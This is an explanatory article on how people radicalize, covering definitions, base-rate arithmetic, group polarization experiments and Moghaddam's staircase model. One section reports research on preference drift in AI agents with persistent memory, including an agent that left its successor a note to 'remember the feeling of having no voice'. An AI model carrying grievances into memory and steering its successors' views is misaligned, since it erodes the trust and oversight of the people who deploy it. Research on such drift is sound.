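# How people become radicalized: social-psychological models, their evidence, and which mechanisms could occur in AI agents with persistent memory

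## What radicalization means and what a model of it must explain

Radicalization is the process by which people come to hold extreme political or religious views, or come to take part in political violence. Psychologists, political scientists, sociologists and criminologists study it, and many governments run programmes to prevent it. Neumann (2013), in *The trouble with radicalization*, found hardly any academic use of the word before the early 2000s and tied its rise to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The term entered European policy after bombers killed 191 people on public transport in Madrid in 2004 and 52 in London in 2005. Several of the attackers had been born or had grown up in the country they attacked (Muro 2017, *What does radicalisation look like?*), and governments wanted to know how they had come to do so.

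Earlier research on terrorism dealt mostly with groups' grievances, demands, propaganda and sources of support. Newer work follows the path a person takes into such a group. Cottee's *Radicalisation Discourse*, a review for the UK Commission for Countering Extremism, attributes the shift partly to governments, which hoped to stop people before they joined.

### Extreme belief or violent act

Neumann defines radicalization, at its simplest, as the process whereby people become extremists. Few researchers dispute that it is a process, although Hafez and Mullins (2015), in *The Radicalization Puzzle*, would drop the word because it suggests an orderly sequence that nobody has found. "Extremist" causes more trouble because it can describe either what a person wants, such as a state that denies rights to one race, or the methods a person will use, whatever the goal. Someone who advocates racial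 dictatorship but never breaks a law is an extremist only in aims, while someone who firebombs offices to win a modest change in animal-welfare rules is an extremist only in methods.

Official definitions differ on whether radicalization is a change of ideas or also of conduct. In 2009 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police described a movement from moderate, mainstream beliefs to extremist views. Charles Allen, an official of the US Department of Homeland Security, added the willingness to use, support or facilitate violence. The British government described people who come to support terrorism and, in some cases, join terrorist groups. Neumann calls a change of ideas cognitive radicalization and a change of conduct behavioural radicalization. Plainer names are radicalization of opinion, which is movement toward beliefs that justify illegal or violent political action, and radicalization of action,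 which is movement toward taking part in it. Radicalization of action can occur with or without a prior change of opinion. Hafez and Mullins judge radicalization of opinion to be much more common.

Using separate terms for radical belief and violent action makes it possible to test whether one leads to the other. If radicalization is defined as a progression from belief to violence, the claim that belief leads to violence becomes true by definition.

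The psychologists John Horgan and Randy Borum wanted to go further and give the study of opinion only a minor role. Horgan complained in 2011 that researchers' preoccupation with extremist belief had limited what they learned about terrorist behaviour, and Borum argued that many terrorists are not deeply ideological. Neumann replied that no serious scholar treats belief as the sole cause, but that conduct often makes no sense without it: Irish Republican Army recruits blew up police stations while Tibetans resisted peacefully, in part because the two movements taught different things about violence. Both sides accept that radicals far outnumber terrorists and that some terrorists hold only shallow beliefs. They disagree about how much belief explains in the remaining cases, and a definition ought to leave that open.

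The boundaries between kinds of political action are also blurred. Joschka Fischer, later Germany's foreign minister, spoke at peaceful student demonstrations, fought in street battles as a member of the group Revolutionary Struggle, and in 1973 beat a police officer on camera. He never joined a terrorist organization, though several close friends did. Neumann uses the case to show how easily members of one movement pass between leafleting, rioting and more serious violence. According to START, a consortium of terrorism researchers, the psychologists Sophia Moskalenko and Clark McCauley distinguish "activism", a readiness for legal and non-violent political action, from "radicalism", a readiness for illegal and violent action.

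### Extreme by whose standard?

Whether a view counts as radical depends on what is mainstream, which varies by place and time. Neumann notes that free speech would be a radical principle in North Korea, and that gay marriage seemed radical in Western countries in the 1980s. In *The Concept of Radicalization as a Source of Confusion* (2010), the historian Mark Sedgwick reviewed the definitions then in use and found no consensus. He attributes this partly to people using the word in three settings (security, the integration of minorities, and foreign policy) and pursuing a different agenda in each. A person who counts as radicalized in a debate about integration may be of no interest to a security service. Sedgwick recommends that people stop treating radicalization as an absolute concept.

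The vagueness of the term "radicalization" has practical effects. *Radicalism isn't the problem* (Sedgwick, 2019) describes a European country where counter-radicalization grew to include campaigns against playground bullying and for celebrating Constitution Day. Funding explains some of this growth, since people who want a share of it have an interest in portraying whatever they oppose as radical. In Neumann's German example, domestic intelligence services kept the Left party under surveillance in states with conservative governments, while the same party had sat in governing coalitions in left-wing states.

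Arun Kundnani (2015), in *Counter-terrorism policy and re-analysing extremism*, makes a political version of the objection. British ministers defined extremism as opposition to British values, a definition Kundnani considers meaningless. The label has also been applied badly before, as when critics repeatedly accused Martin Luther King of extremism in the 1960s. Kundnani also objects that scholars of radicalization look for the cause in religious ideology and leave out state violence. Convictions for terrorism-related crimes in Britain more than doubled between 2003 and 2006, then fell back to their earlier level by 2009. Kundnani attributes much of the rise to Britain's part in the Iraq war, because the militants' theology had not changed in the meantime. The figures are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it, because convictions also depend on police effort and new offences,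 and Parliament passed a new Terrorism Act in 2006.

Neumann concedes that people will always dispute the meaning of radicalization, and contrasts it with terrorism, which has a recognizable core in a violent tactic. Defining radicalization in terms of illegal or violent action makes its meaning somewhat firmer. The test is then what a person thinks it is right to do, however far their opinions are from the average. But this definition depends partly on local law, so it puts a civil-rights protester who peacefully broke a segregation ordinance in the same category as an arsonist. A writer who needs to distinguish them has to say whether the criterion is illegality or violence. McCauley and Moskalenko define radicalization more broadly, as coming to think, feel and act on behalf of one side in a conflict, whichever side that is, so governments can radicalize as well as their enemies. Hafez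 and Mullins find this definition too general for the study of terrorism.

### Shared causes, rare violence

The conditions that supposedly cause radicalization are common, but political violence is rare. Sedgwick lived in Cairo until 2007 and found that most Egyptians accepted the idea of a clash of civilizations between Islam and the West, a view that counted as radical in Europe. Only a tiny percentage of the millions who held it had ever thought of joining the clash, and fewer had done so.

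The arithmetic is worth doing once in full. Suppose that 1 person in 100,000 commits an act of political violence, and that some factor, say a strong sense of injustice, is present in 60% of offenders and 10% of everyone. A population of 1 million then contains 10 offenders, 6 of them with the factor, and 100,000 people with the factor in all. So about 6 in every 100,000 people with the factor offend, and the other 99,994 do not. Writing O for offending and F for the factor, the same sum is:

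P(O given F) = P(F given O) × P(O) / P(F) = 0.6 × 0.00001 / 0.1 = 0.00006

Among the 900,000 people without the factor, 4 are offenders, or about 0.44 per 100,000. A person with the factor is thus more than 13 times as likely to offend as a person without it, but will still almost certainly not offend. Researchers call a trait or circumstance a risk factor if it is statistically associated with an outcome, whether or not it causes that outcome.

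Adding factors has limited benefit. If three factors were each as common as the first and independent of one another, about 216 in 100,000 people with all three would offend, or 1 in 460. But 78% of offenders would lack at least one of the three, so looking only for people with the full set would miss most offenders.

Real rates can be even lower. Marc Sageman (2021), in *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate*, estimates that about 3 in every 100 million people in the West become jihadist terrorists each year. The Intercept (2017) reproduces his example of police screening 25 million Muslims with a hypothetical profile that catches all 22 terrorists who emerge in a year and wrongly flags only 1% of the people screened. The police would jail 250,000 people by mistake, more than 11,000 for each terrorist.

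Few studies directly compare offenders with the public. *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) compared 125 terrorists who had acted or planned to act alone with 2,108 people from an online survey panel. The terrorists more often had criminal convictions, a diagnosed mental disorder, a recent crisis or an experience of prejudice or injustice. The survey respondents more often reported a death in the family, money problems, chronic stress and disrespect from others. Among the respondents, 12.8% agreed at least mildly that violence was an acceptable way to reach their goals, and 19.6% of those who answered direct questions had engaged with an extremist group's propaganda. No single factor predicted violent extremism. Some of the gap in everyday troubles is probably an artefact, because the researchers took the terrorists' histories from court papers and news reports,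 which rarely mention minor troubles such as a broken promise. The groups also differed in sex, with men making up nearly 98% of the terrorists and 45% of the respondents.

Most studies start with people who have already turned violent and work backwards. The sociologist Hilary Pilkington, writing for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, objects that this makes violence look like the natural outcome. Researchers in Pilkington's European project instead went into 19 Islamist and far-right milieus and interviewed nearly 400 people aged 15 to 30. One Norwegian participant came to call himself a Nazi, balked at the violence his movement advocated, and moved to a non-violent anti-Islam group. In Britain, the English Defence League expelled a man while it was trying to shed its violent image, and he went on to found a movement devoted to violent action.

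A model of radicalization therefore has to explain why a few people radicalize while most of their neighbours, under the same conditions, do not. Five accounts have been especially influential. In research on group polarization, discussion among like-minded people moves their average view further in the direction they already leaned. Fathali Moghaddam's staircase model describes terrorism as the top of a six-floor climb. Most people stay on the ground floor, very few reach the top, and those who climb see fewer and fewer options. McCauley and Moskalenko's two-pyramids model has one pyramid for opinion and another for action, and attributes movement up either one to many mechanisms, most of them reactions to conflict between groups. Arie Kruglanski and colleagues argue that the significance quest, the desire to matter and be respected, leads to violent extremism when a narrative justifies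 violence and a network supports it. Theorists of echo chambers focus on settings where people hear mainly from those who agree with them and learn to distrust outside voices.

### Kinds of evidence and how to read them

Only laboratory experiments, in which researchers assign people to conditions at random, give firm grounds for causal claims. Researchers cannot ethically produce real violence, so they measure a milder outcome, often within the hour, as a shift on an attitude scale.

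Surveys can reach large numbers of ordinary people and show how common a view is and which views occur together. They don't establish the direction of cause, and respondents may hide what they think. To get around this concealment, Clemmow and colleagues asked respondents only how many statements on a list applied to them, and gave half of them a list with one sensitive statement added. The difference between the two groups' averages should give the share of people to whom that statement applies. For online contact with extremists, the estimate was minus 40%, which is impossible, so the team relied on direct questions instead.

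Offender databases, which researchers code from court records and press reports, cover real violence but often lack a comparison group. One systematic review of 50 empirical articles on violent extremism found only six with a control group. A close study of one person or group can prove that a path exists, or disprove a claim that everyone takes the same path, but it cannot show how many people take it. Former members also have reasons to shape their stories. Cottee observes that people who joined the Islamic State later described themselves as "brainwashed", which reduces their responsibility.

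A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies into an average effect, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Faults in the studies carry over to the average, which can also mislead if it mixes attitudes with violent acts. There are also fewer studies with original data than the volume of writing suggests. Cottee found that 13 of the 50 most cited articles on radicalization and deradicalization rested substantially on new data, and only one on original interviews with terrorist offenders. Other reviewers, counting any use of primary sources, estimate that about half of all terrorism research uses them.

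Two statistics recur in these studies. A correlation, r, measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. By the statistician Jacob Cohen's rough convention, an r of 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large. Squaring r gives the share of variation the two quantities have in common, so an r of 0.3 corresponds to 9%. Cohen's d measures the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. A d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that the average member of the higher group outscores about 69% of the lower one.

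A correlation with a rare outcome depends heavily on how the sample was drawn. In the worked example above, the r between the factor and offending across the whole population is only about 0.005, even though the factor multiplies the risk by 13. If a researcher sampled equal numbers of offenders and non-offenders from that population, r would be about 0.52. Both figures are correct, but the larger one does not show how many people with the factor will offend.

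### Why the question now extends to AI agents

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions and follow instructions. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as running code, sending messages or editing files. At each step, the model can take into account only the text in its context window, which is limited in size. Developers work around this limit with persistent memory, text that an agent stores and rereads in later sessions while the model itself stays unchanged. OpenClaw, the open-source framework studied in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), connects language models to persistent memory, tools, schedules and messaging channels.

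An agent with persistent memory can carry a view from one session to the next, because anything it writes down, including a complaint about its working conditions, can become part of the text from which a later session starts. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Hall and Nguyen (2026) studied what they call preference drift in agents under poor working conditions. They open with a note that an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote to its successor, which included the advice to "remember the feeling of having no voice". The successor would read that sentence whether or not there was any feeling to remember. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, says in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy* that this is a concern because agents are going to do a great deal on people's behalf, and people need some reason to trust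 them with it.

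## Group polarization: discussion among the like-minded makes views more extreme

Group polarization is the oldest of the five accounts and has the most laboratory experiments behind it. A group polarizes when discussion moves its average view further in the direction it already leaned. A union branch that mildly favours a strike before a meeting and strongly favours it afterwards has polarized, even if its members now agree with one another more than they did. In everyday speech, "polarization" more often means opinion division, in which a population splits into separate camps. *Knowledge through social networks* (2024) warns that the two senses often conflict, and much confusion in the literature comes from mixing them.

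### From the risky shift to group polarization

In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student in management at MIT, tested the common belief that groups are more cautious than individuals. Stoner's thesis, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, used problems in which an imaginary character chooses between a safe option and a risky one that would be much better if it succeeded. In a typical example by David Myers, a psychologist who later studied the same question, Helen makes a comfortable living writing westerns and has an idea for a serious novel, which could make her name or earn her nothing. The participant picks the lowest chance of success, from 1 in 10 to 10 in 10, at which Helen should try. Stoner's participants answered alone, then discussed each problem in a small group and agreed on an answer. The groups usually accepted more risk than their members had on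 average beforehand.

Psychologists had expected the opposite. In *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking* (1962), Michael Wallach, Nathan Kogan and Daryl Bem used 12 such problems and also collected private answers after the discussion. These had shifted as much as the group decisions, so members were not merely giving way in public. The shift was still there two to six weeks later, and people who had no discussion did not shift.

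But on some problems groups became more cautious. Another of Myers's characters, Roger, has two children, a secure but badly paid job and no savings, and is thinking of selling his life insurance to buy a speculative stock. Most people answering alone advise Roger to be careful, and groups advise this more firmly. Discussion seemed to strengthen whichever leaning people already had.

Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni proposed this in 1969 and tested it on political opinions that did not involve risk. Their participants were 140 male secondary school students in France, according to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*. The students rated statements about President de Gaulle and about Americans on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. They then discussed each statement in small groups, agreed on a common rating, and rated the statements privately again. They became more favourable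 to de Gaulle and more hostile to Americans, and these shifts persisted in their private ratings.

A year later Myers and George Bishop sorted high school students into more and less prejudiced groups and had them discuss racial questions, such as whether a homeowner's property rights should outweigh open housing. They did not ask the groups to agree. *Group-Induced Extremization* (Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, 1973) collected the average ratings from these experiments and several others, including one by Colin Fraser, Celia Gouge and Michael Billig on dilemmas like Helen's.

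| Experiment | What people rated | Scale | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscovici and Zavalloni, 1969 | De Gaulle | −3 to +3 | 0.90 | 1.18 |
| Moscovici and Zavalloni, 1969 | Americans | −3 to +3 | −0.61 | −1.09 |
| Myers and Bishop, 1970 | Racial issues, more prejudiced groups | −9 to +9 | about −1.1 | −3.01 |
| Myers and Bishop, 1970 | Racial issues, less prejudiced groups | −9 to +9 | 2.94 | 3.41 |
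| Fraser, Gouge and Billig, 1971 | Dilemmas on which people leaned to risk | 1 (risky) to 7 | 2.42 | 1.67 |
| Fraser, Gouge and Billig, 1971 | Dilemmas on which people leaned to caution | 1 (risky) to 7 | 5.27 | 5.45 |

The gap between Myers and Bishop's two sets of students grew from about 4 points to about 6.4, mostly because the more prejudiced groups moved. So polarization within separate groups can produce division between them. But the shifts are small and uneven. The French students' approval of de Gaulle ended at 1.18 on a scale that runs to 3, which is still mild. Fraser and colleagues found a reliable shift only on the dilemmas where people leaned toward risk.

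A group's average can also become more extreme when no individual does. Lamm and colleagues illustrate this with four people who start at +5, +2, +1 and −2, an average of +1.5. If the dissenter moves from −2 to 0 and nobody else changes, the average rises to +2, even though the only person who moved became more moderate. Lamm and colleagues argued that most of the early results came from a minority drifting toward the majority in this way. This matters for radicalization, which requires some people to adopt more extreme views than they held before. An experiment by Kogan and Wallach did not find that individuals became more extreme. Myers and Bishop did find this in 1971, using only questions on which most of the students already leaned clearly to one side. Lamm and colleagues thought that this result needed replication.

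### Three explanations

Psychologists have proposed three main mechanisms. According to the persuasive-arguments explanation, each person enters the discussion with a few reasons for their view, and in a group that leans one way, most of those reasons favour the same side. Most of the new reasons that members hear from each other therefore favour that side too, so each member leaves with a stronger case than they brought. Quillette's *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* (2019) gives the example of a group that tends to regard Israel as the aggressor in the Middle East, whose members will hear many arguments for that view and few against it. Myers and Bishop counted the arguments in their 1971 experiment and found that 76% supported the side the students already favoured. The shift tended to be larger where that share was larger.

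Both speaking and listening contribute to polarization. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) found that people who repeat their own view during a discussion move further toward the extreme. Members also encourage one another. In a study of 15 groups by Renée Meyers and colleagues, reported in Stiff and Mongeau's *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings* (2016), the side that began as the majority prevailed nearly 80% of the time. Its members spent more of the discussion endorsing and extending each other's points, support that a lone dissenter lacks.

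According to the social-comparison explanation, people can shift without hearing any new argument. They like to think that they hold the attitudes their group values, and hold them somewhat more strongly than the average member does. Before the discussion, they tend to underestimate how strongly the others hold those attitudes. A typical person would advise Helen to write the novel at 4 chances in 10 but thinks most others would want 5 or 6. The discussion reveals that many others are just as bold. Anyone who wants to stay ahead of the average, or who had been holding back for fear of seeming odd, now has a reason to go further. In support of this account, studies have found that people still shift when they see only the others' answers, without reasons, though usually by less than after a full discussion.

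These two mechanisms are hard to tell apart in ordinary conversation, because anyone who gives an argument also reveals their position. For *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* (1978), Amiram Vinokur and Eugene Burnstein studied 455 undergraduates in groups that were evenly split. If members compare themselves mainly with their own side, each half should become more extreme, widening the gap between them. If arguments cause the shift, the gap should narrow, because each half hears good reasons from the other. The study found that the gap narrowed. Burnstein and Vinokur had already argued, in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* (1977), that arguments alone could explain group polarization. Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron had maintained that people shift because of comparison and that arguments help them do it.

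Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis partly settled the matter. Stiff and Mongeau report its average correlations as r = 0.75 for persuasive arguments, a very large effect by Cohen's convention, and r = 0.44 for social comparison, which is between medium and large. Isenberg concluded that both processes are real and that they nearly always occur together outside the laboratory. These correlations measure how closely people's shifts followed the arguments or positions that experimenters showed them, not how far people moved. Even shifts of a quarter of a point can correlate strongly with the arguments.

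Neither average covers the third explanation, self-categorization, which John Turner and colleagues developed in the 1980s. In their view, people who think of themselves as members of a group try to hold the view that is typical of it. The typical view, or prototype, is the one that best sets the group apart from outsiders while still fitting the members. For each member's position, the theory uses a ratio:

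average distance from outsiders / average distance from fellow members

The prototype is the position with the highest ratio. Suppose four members stand at +1, +2, +3 and +4 on a scale from −9 to +9, and the outsiders they have in mind all stand at −2. The member at +3 is 5 points from the outsiders and on average 1.33 from the other members, so the ratio is 3.75. The member at +2 is just as close to the other members but only 4 points from the outsiders, so the ratio is 3. The ratios at +1 and +4 are no higher than 3. The group therefore converges on +3, above its original average of 2.5. If the outsiders stood at +7 instead, the prototype would be +2 and the group would become more moderate.

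Unlike the other two, this theory therefore predicts that the direction of the shift depends on whom the group compares itself with. The early evidence that outsiders affect the shift is thin. Willem Doise had students discuss their own school and found a larger shift when they also had to estimate what students at a rival school thought of it. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and it disappeared when the students answered privately afterwards.

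### When a more extreme view is justified

A shift after discussion may be an error, but it may also be what the evidence supports. Imagine three jurors who begin with even odds, 1 to 1, that a defendant is guilty. Each notices a different detail in the testimony, and each detail is 1.5 times as likely to appear if the defendant is guilty as if they are innocent. Statisticians call that number a likelihood ratio, and a juror applies it by multiplying the odds. Each juror alone arrives at odds of 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 1.5 / 2.5 = 60%. If the details are independent pieces of evidence and the jurors share them, each juror should multiply by all three:

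1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375, and 3.375 / 4.375 ≈ 0.77

Everyone came in at 60% and everyone should leave at about 77%. The group has polarized, and each member has reasoned correctly.

Now suppose that all three noticed the same detail. The conversation adds no evidence, so 60% is still the right answer, but a juror who counts the other two opinions as separate confirmations will mistakenly arrive at 77%. The error grows with the size of the group. Ten people who got their opinion from the same article should stay at 60%, but if each treats the other nine as independent sources, they will end up above 98%.

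Quillette treats this sort of corroboration as a mechanism separate from information and social comparison. Discovering that others agree makes people more confident, and Wolfgang Stroebe and Fraser, among others, found that people with more extreme positions are also surer of them. The increase in confidence is reasonable if the others formed their opinions independently, but members of a close group often have not.

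Even new and independent arguments can mislead if the group's membership determines which ones come up. Suppose a question has six arguments on each side, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in its own direction, so that a person who knew all twelve would be at 50%. Three people each know three arguments in favour and one against, which gives each of them odds of 1.5² = 2.25 to 1, or 69%. Together they know all six arguments in favour and three against, so after sharing everything they have three more for than against and move to 77%. They all know more than they did and have weighed it correctly, but they are further from the 50% that the full set of arguments supports. To correct for this, a member would have to ask what an outsider would have brought up.

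### Sunstein's law and Fishkin's reply

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought these experiments into law and political theory. *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999) describes how deliberation tends to move groups, and the individuals in them, toward a more extreme position in the direction they already leaned. People who oppose the minimum wage, for example, are likely to oppose it more after talking to each other. Sunstein's book *Going to Extremes* (2009) refers to hundreds of studies in more than a dozen countries, including Afghanistan, Taiwan and Germany.

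In 2005 David Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested the rule on ordinary citizens in Colorado. They recruited about 60 people from Boulder, a liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one, and put them into ten small groups with others from the same city. The groups discussed a treaty on global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Members of each group agreed with one another more after the discussion. The Boulder groups generally moved further left and the Colorado Springs groups further right, widening the gap between the cities. The study was small, but its participants were adults discussing live political questions.

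Schkade and Sunstein also studied US federal appeals courts, where panels of three judges make decisions that have consequences. A Republican appointee votes much more conservatively when sitting with two other Republican appointees than when the panel includes at least one Democratic appointee. Democratic appointees likewise vote much more liberally when they sit only with each other. Because the pattern only relates votes to panel composition, it fits any of the three mechanisms. Judges may also be reluctant to provoke a colleague's written dissent, an incentive that groups of students or neighbours do not have.

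People do not seem to notice the effect in themselves. Jessica Keating and colleagues (2013) had small groups of like-minded people compare Barack Obama and George W. Bush as presidents. Afterwards, the members underestimated how much their views had changed because they misremembered their original views.

The main challenge to Sunstein's law comes from James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford who organizes Deliberative Polls. A Deliberative Poll brings together a random sample of the public and gives them briefing materials that set out competing arguments. Participants discuss the issues in small moderated groups, question experts, and fill in a confidential questionnaire before and after deliberating. Nobody asks the groups to reach agreement. Sunstein (2000) acknowledged that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarize, and attributed this to the setting, particularly the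 briefing materials.

Fishkin, Robert Luskin and colleagues returned to the question in *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), using results from 21 Deliberative Polls. They found no routine or strong group polarization, and the slight tendency they did find was toward moderation. Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "deliberation". Sunstein uses the word for nearly any group discussion, whereas Fishkin and colleagues reserve it for a serious and even-handed weighing of the merits, which they treat as the high end of a continuum. By their standard, people who agree and never consider the opposing case are hardly deliberating.

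The rest of the dispute is about which feature of a Deliberative Poll prevents the shift. Unlike the Colorado groups, these polls have mixed membership, moderators, balanced materials and no pressure to agree. A Finnish experiment by Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Kimmo Grönlund (2019) separated some of these features. All the groups were like-minded, but some had a facilitator and rules of discussion and others talked freely. Opinions became more extreme in the free discussions but not in the groups with rules, so mixed membership is not the only thing that can prevent the shift. More discussion is not enough to produce a shift either, and this may also be true of AI agents. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, found that some rules increased discussion in simulated groups of AI agents without making group opinions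 more extreme. Lamm and colleagues wrote in 1973 that discussion makes views more extreme only where most members start on the same side.

### From discussion to extremism and violence

Sunstein argues that like-minded people are especially likely to go to extremes when they talk mainly to one another. *Going to Extremes* uses this idea to connect the rise of fascism in the 1930s, student radicalism in the 1960s and Islamist terrorism in the 1990s. *Deliberative Trouble?*, the article in which Sunstein conceded the point about Fishkin's groups, applies the same mechanism to extremist organizations, criminal conspiracies, juries, university faculties and families. It calls discussion inside such closed circles enclave deliberation and regards it as both a danger and a safeguard, because private meetings can harden a violent faction but can also allow people whom the rest of society ignores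 to work out a just complaint.

Group polarization occurs in too many kinds of groups to explain by itself why a few become violent. Faculties and families rarely do, and neither do most political groups whose members agree with each other. A group also moves in the direction it already leaned, so polarization might explain how a circle with some sympathy for violence came to have more, but not where that sympathy came from. Clark McCauley and Mary Segal, who studied terrorist groups in the 1980s, therefore began their account earlier, with a shared grievance that brings people together. In their view, the group then becomes more extreme as its members lose contact with moderating influences.

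Cases of this kind are easy to find but hard to interpret. A senior member of the Islamic State said in an interview published in 2014 that the movement would not exist without the American prison in Iraq where its founders met, because they had so much time there to sit and plan. But the detainees were not a random sample of Iraqis, and some were already committed militants. The same problem affects most observations of extremist groups, because people tend to join groups whose views they already share. Experimenters avoid it by controlling who talks to whom, but the shifts they find are a fraction of a point on a rating scale, and they usually measure them within minutes or hours. Wallach and colleagues followed up after two to six weeks, which is unusually long, but their study concerned advice to imaginary people.

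A few studies come closer to measuring behaviour. Laura Smith and Tom Postmes (2011) found that when people share a negative impression of a group such as immigrants, discussing it makes them more willing to discriminate. But willingness reported on a questionnaire is still an attitude, and discrimination is usually much less extreme than violence. Thomas Dishion and colleagues reported in 1999 that programmes meant to help delinquent teenagers by bringing them together in groups had increased their problem behaviour. The programmes also gave the teenagers new friends and time to spend with them, so the discussions may account for only part of the increase.

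## The staircase model: a climb through narrowing options

Research on group polarization starts with people who have already found one another and lean the same way. Fathali Moghaddam, a psychologist at Georgetown University, tried to cover the whole path from an ordinary sense of unfairness to the killing of civilians. His 2005 paper in *American Psychologist*, *The Staircase to Terrorism*, describes a building with a ground floor, five floors above it, and a staircase that narrows toward the top. Whether a person climbs depends on which doors they believe are open to them on their current floor. At the top, killing, dying or both seem like the only options left.

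Moghaddam offered the staircase metaphor to organize what psychologists already knew and to guide new research. *Terrorisme*, a University of Bergen thesis (Lygre, 2009), lists three sources for it: Moghaddam's own experience of Islamic societies, in-depth studies of captured terrorists, and research on behaviour within and between groups. Moghaddam gave no specific references for them. The model deals mainly with Islamist terrorism.

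### The six floors

On the ground floor, people judge whether the world treats them fairly. The process here is relative deprivation, the resentful judgement that they or their group have less than they deserve. *The Radicalization of Homegrown Jihadists* (King and Taylor, 2011) traces the idea to a survey of American troops in the Second World War. The air force promoted men far more often than the military police did, yet airmen complained more about promotion, because those who missed out kept seeing others rise. Since the feeling depends on the comparison a person makes, it could still contribute to terrorism even though many terrorists come from middle-class families.

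Suppose Adam has an engineering degree and drives a taxi in a capital where one family runs the government. He is not poor by local standards, but the ministries hire engineers from the ruling family's home region, and Adam comes to believe that people from his region get less than they deserve.

People who want to do something about the unfairness climb to the first floor and look for a remedy. Two perceptions matter here: whether talent and effort can improve a person's position, and whether authorities reach decisions fairly, regardless of the outcome (procedural justice). Adam applies for three ministry posts and petitions an official, but nobody replies. Most people in his position would climb no further, because they would find an acceptable opening or believe that one existed. King and Taylor report that people put up with very severe discrimination before they act together against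 it. If even a few members of the group seem to be treated fairly, that helps sustain the belief that the system is just.

People on the second floor are angry and have found no remedy. Moghaddam argues that they often direct their anger at a target that did not cause the problem, which psychologists call displaced aggression. He says leaders in several Middle Eastern countries encourage people to blame the United States, which spares their governments from criticism. Adam can denounce a foreign power in any café, although he could go to prison for criticizing the ruling family.

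On the third floor, people come to see terrorism as morally justified. Moghaddam calls this moral engagement because recruits adopt the organization's morality in place of the government's and do not think of themselves as giving up morality. The organization achieves this through isolation, affiliation, secrecy and fear. It attracts people much as a religious group or sports team does, by giving them somewhere to belong. Adam joins a circle of young men who share his complaint. They become his closest friends, and they tell him to keep their meetings secret from his family.

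Recruits who reach the fourth floor join the organization and learn to divide the world into "us" and "them". They keep their secret work strictly apart from everyday life, and the organization trains them for a role that suits their talents and its needs. Adam is an engineer, so he builds bombs. Moghaddam thought that recruits who reached this floor had almost no chance of leaving alive.

The fifth floor is the attack itself. Moghaddam assumes that people have evolved inhibitions against killing one another, which an attacker has to get around. The attacker can do this by classing civilians as part of the enemy or by exaggerating the differences between them and the attacker's own group. Secrecy also helps, because victims who do not see the attack coming cannot plead. Pressure to conform and obey then pushes the attacker to go through with it. Adam leaves a bomb at a hotel that foreigners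 use and thinks of the guests as soldiers of the power he blames.

### Why so few reach the top

The narrowing staircase offers an answer to the puzzle of shared causes and rare violence, and researchers still cite it for that purpose, as in *Conspiratorial misogyny and the radicalization continuum*. If 1 person in 32 on each floor went on to the next, the share who made all five moves would be:

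(1/32)⁵ = 1/33,554,432, or about 3 in 100 million

This happens to equal Sageman's estimate of how many people in the West become jihadist terrorists each year, so a series of ordinary steps can produce a very rare outcome. But five independent conditions, each true of 1 person in 32, would give the same figure whatever their order. The rarity of terrorism is therefore not evidence for a staircase in particular.

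Moghaddam concluded from the model that arresting or killing the people at the top brings only short-term gains, because conditions on the ground floor will send others up after them. The better long-term policy is prevention through what Moghaddam calls contextualized democracy, in which people take part in decisions and can rise in society by means that fit their own culture. An honest hiring examination might have stopped Adam on the first floor, where a security service could not have picked him out from thousands of other disappointed graduates.

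### Other stage models

Moghaddam's staircase is one of several models that divide radicalization into stages. Randy Borum described four stages in an FBI bulletin. Quintan Wiktorowicz studied the British Islamist group al-Muhajiroun firsthand and described how people come to join it. Mitchell Silber and Arvin Bhatt, analysts at the New York Police Department, based theirs on jihadist plots in Western countries. King and Taylor compared these models with Moghaddam's and one by Marc Sageman.

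| Model | Stages or factors | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Borum, 2003 | "It's not right"; "it's not fair"; "it's your fault"; the other side is evil | Fixed |
| Wiktorowicz, 2004 | A crisis opens the mind to new ideas; religious seeking; acceptance of the group's worldview; joining | Partly fixed |
| Moghaddam, 2005 | Ground floor and five floors above it | Fixed |
| Silber and Bhatt, 2007 | Life before radicalization; a new religious identity; indoctrination; commitment to violent jihad | Fixed |
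| Sageman, 2008 | Moral outrage; belief in a Western war on Islam; personal experience of injustice; contact with like-minded people | None |

King and Taylor found two ideas that recur across the models. Borum's and Moghaddam's models both begin with relative deprivation, and King and Taylor consider it implicit in Wiktorowicz's and Sageman's. A personal crisis, often over identity, is central to the models of Wiktorowicz, Silber and Bhatt, and Sageman. Some experiments support the second idea, since people who feel uncertain tend to harden their attitudes, and joining a well-defined group reduces the uncertainty. But many people have such crises without becoming radical.

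The models conflict over what extremist organizations do. In Moghaddam's and Wiktorowicz's models, an established group takes people in and moves them along. Silber and Bhatt, and Sageman, describe friends who radicalize one another and approach an organization only for training, if at all. King and Taylor favor the second view for Western jihadists, citing a count in which 12 of 21 serious plots between 2004 and 2009 had no direction from an established foreign group. The staircase model has trouble explaining these cases because its upper floors depend on an organization that recruits, trains and assigns roles.

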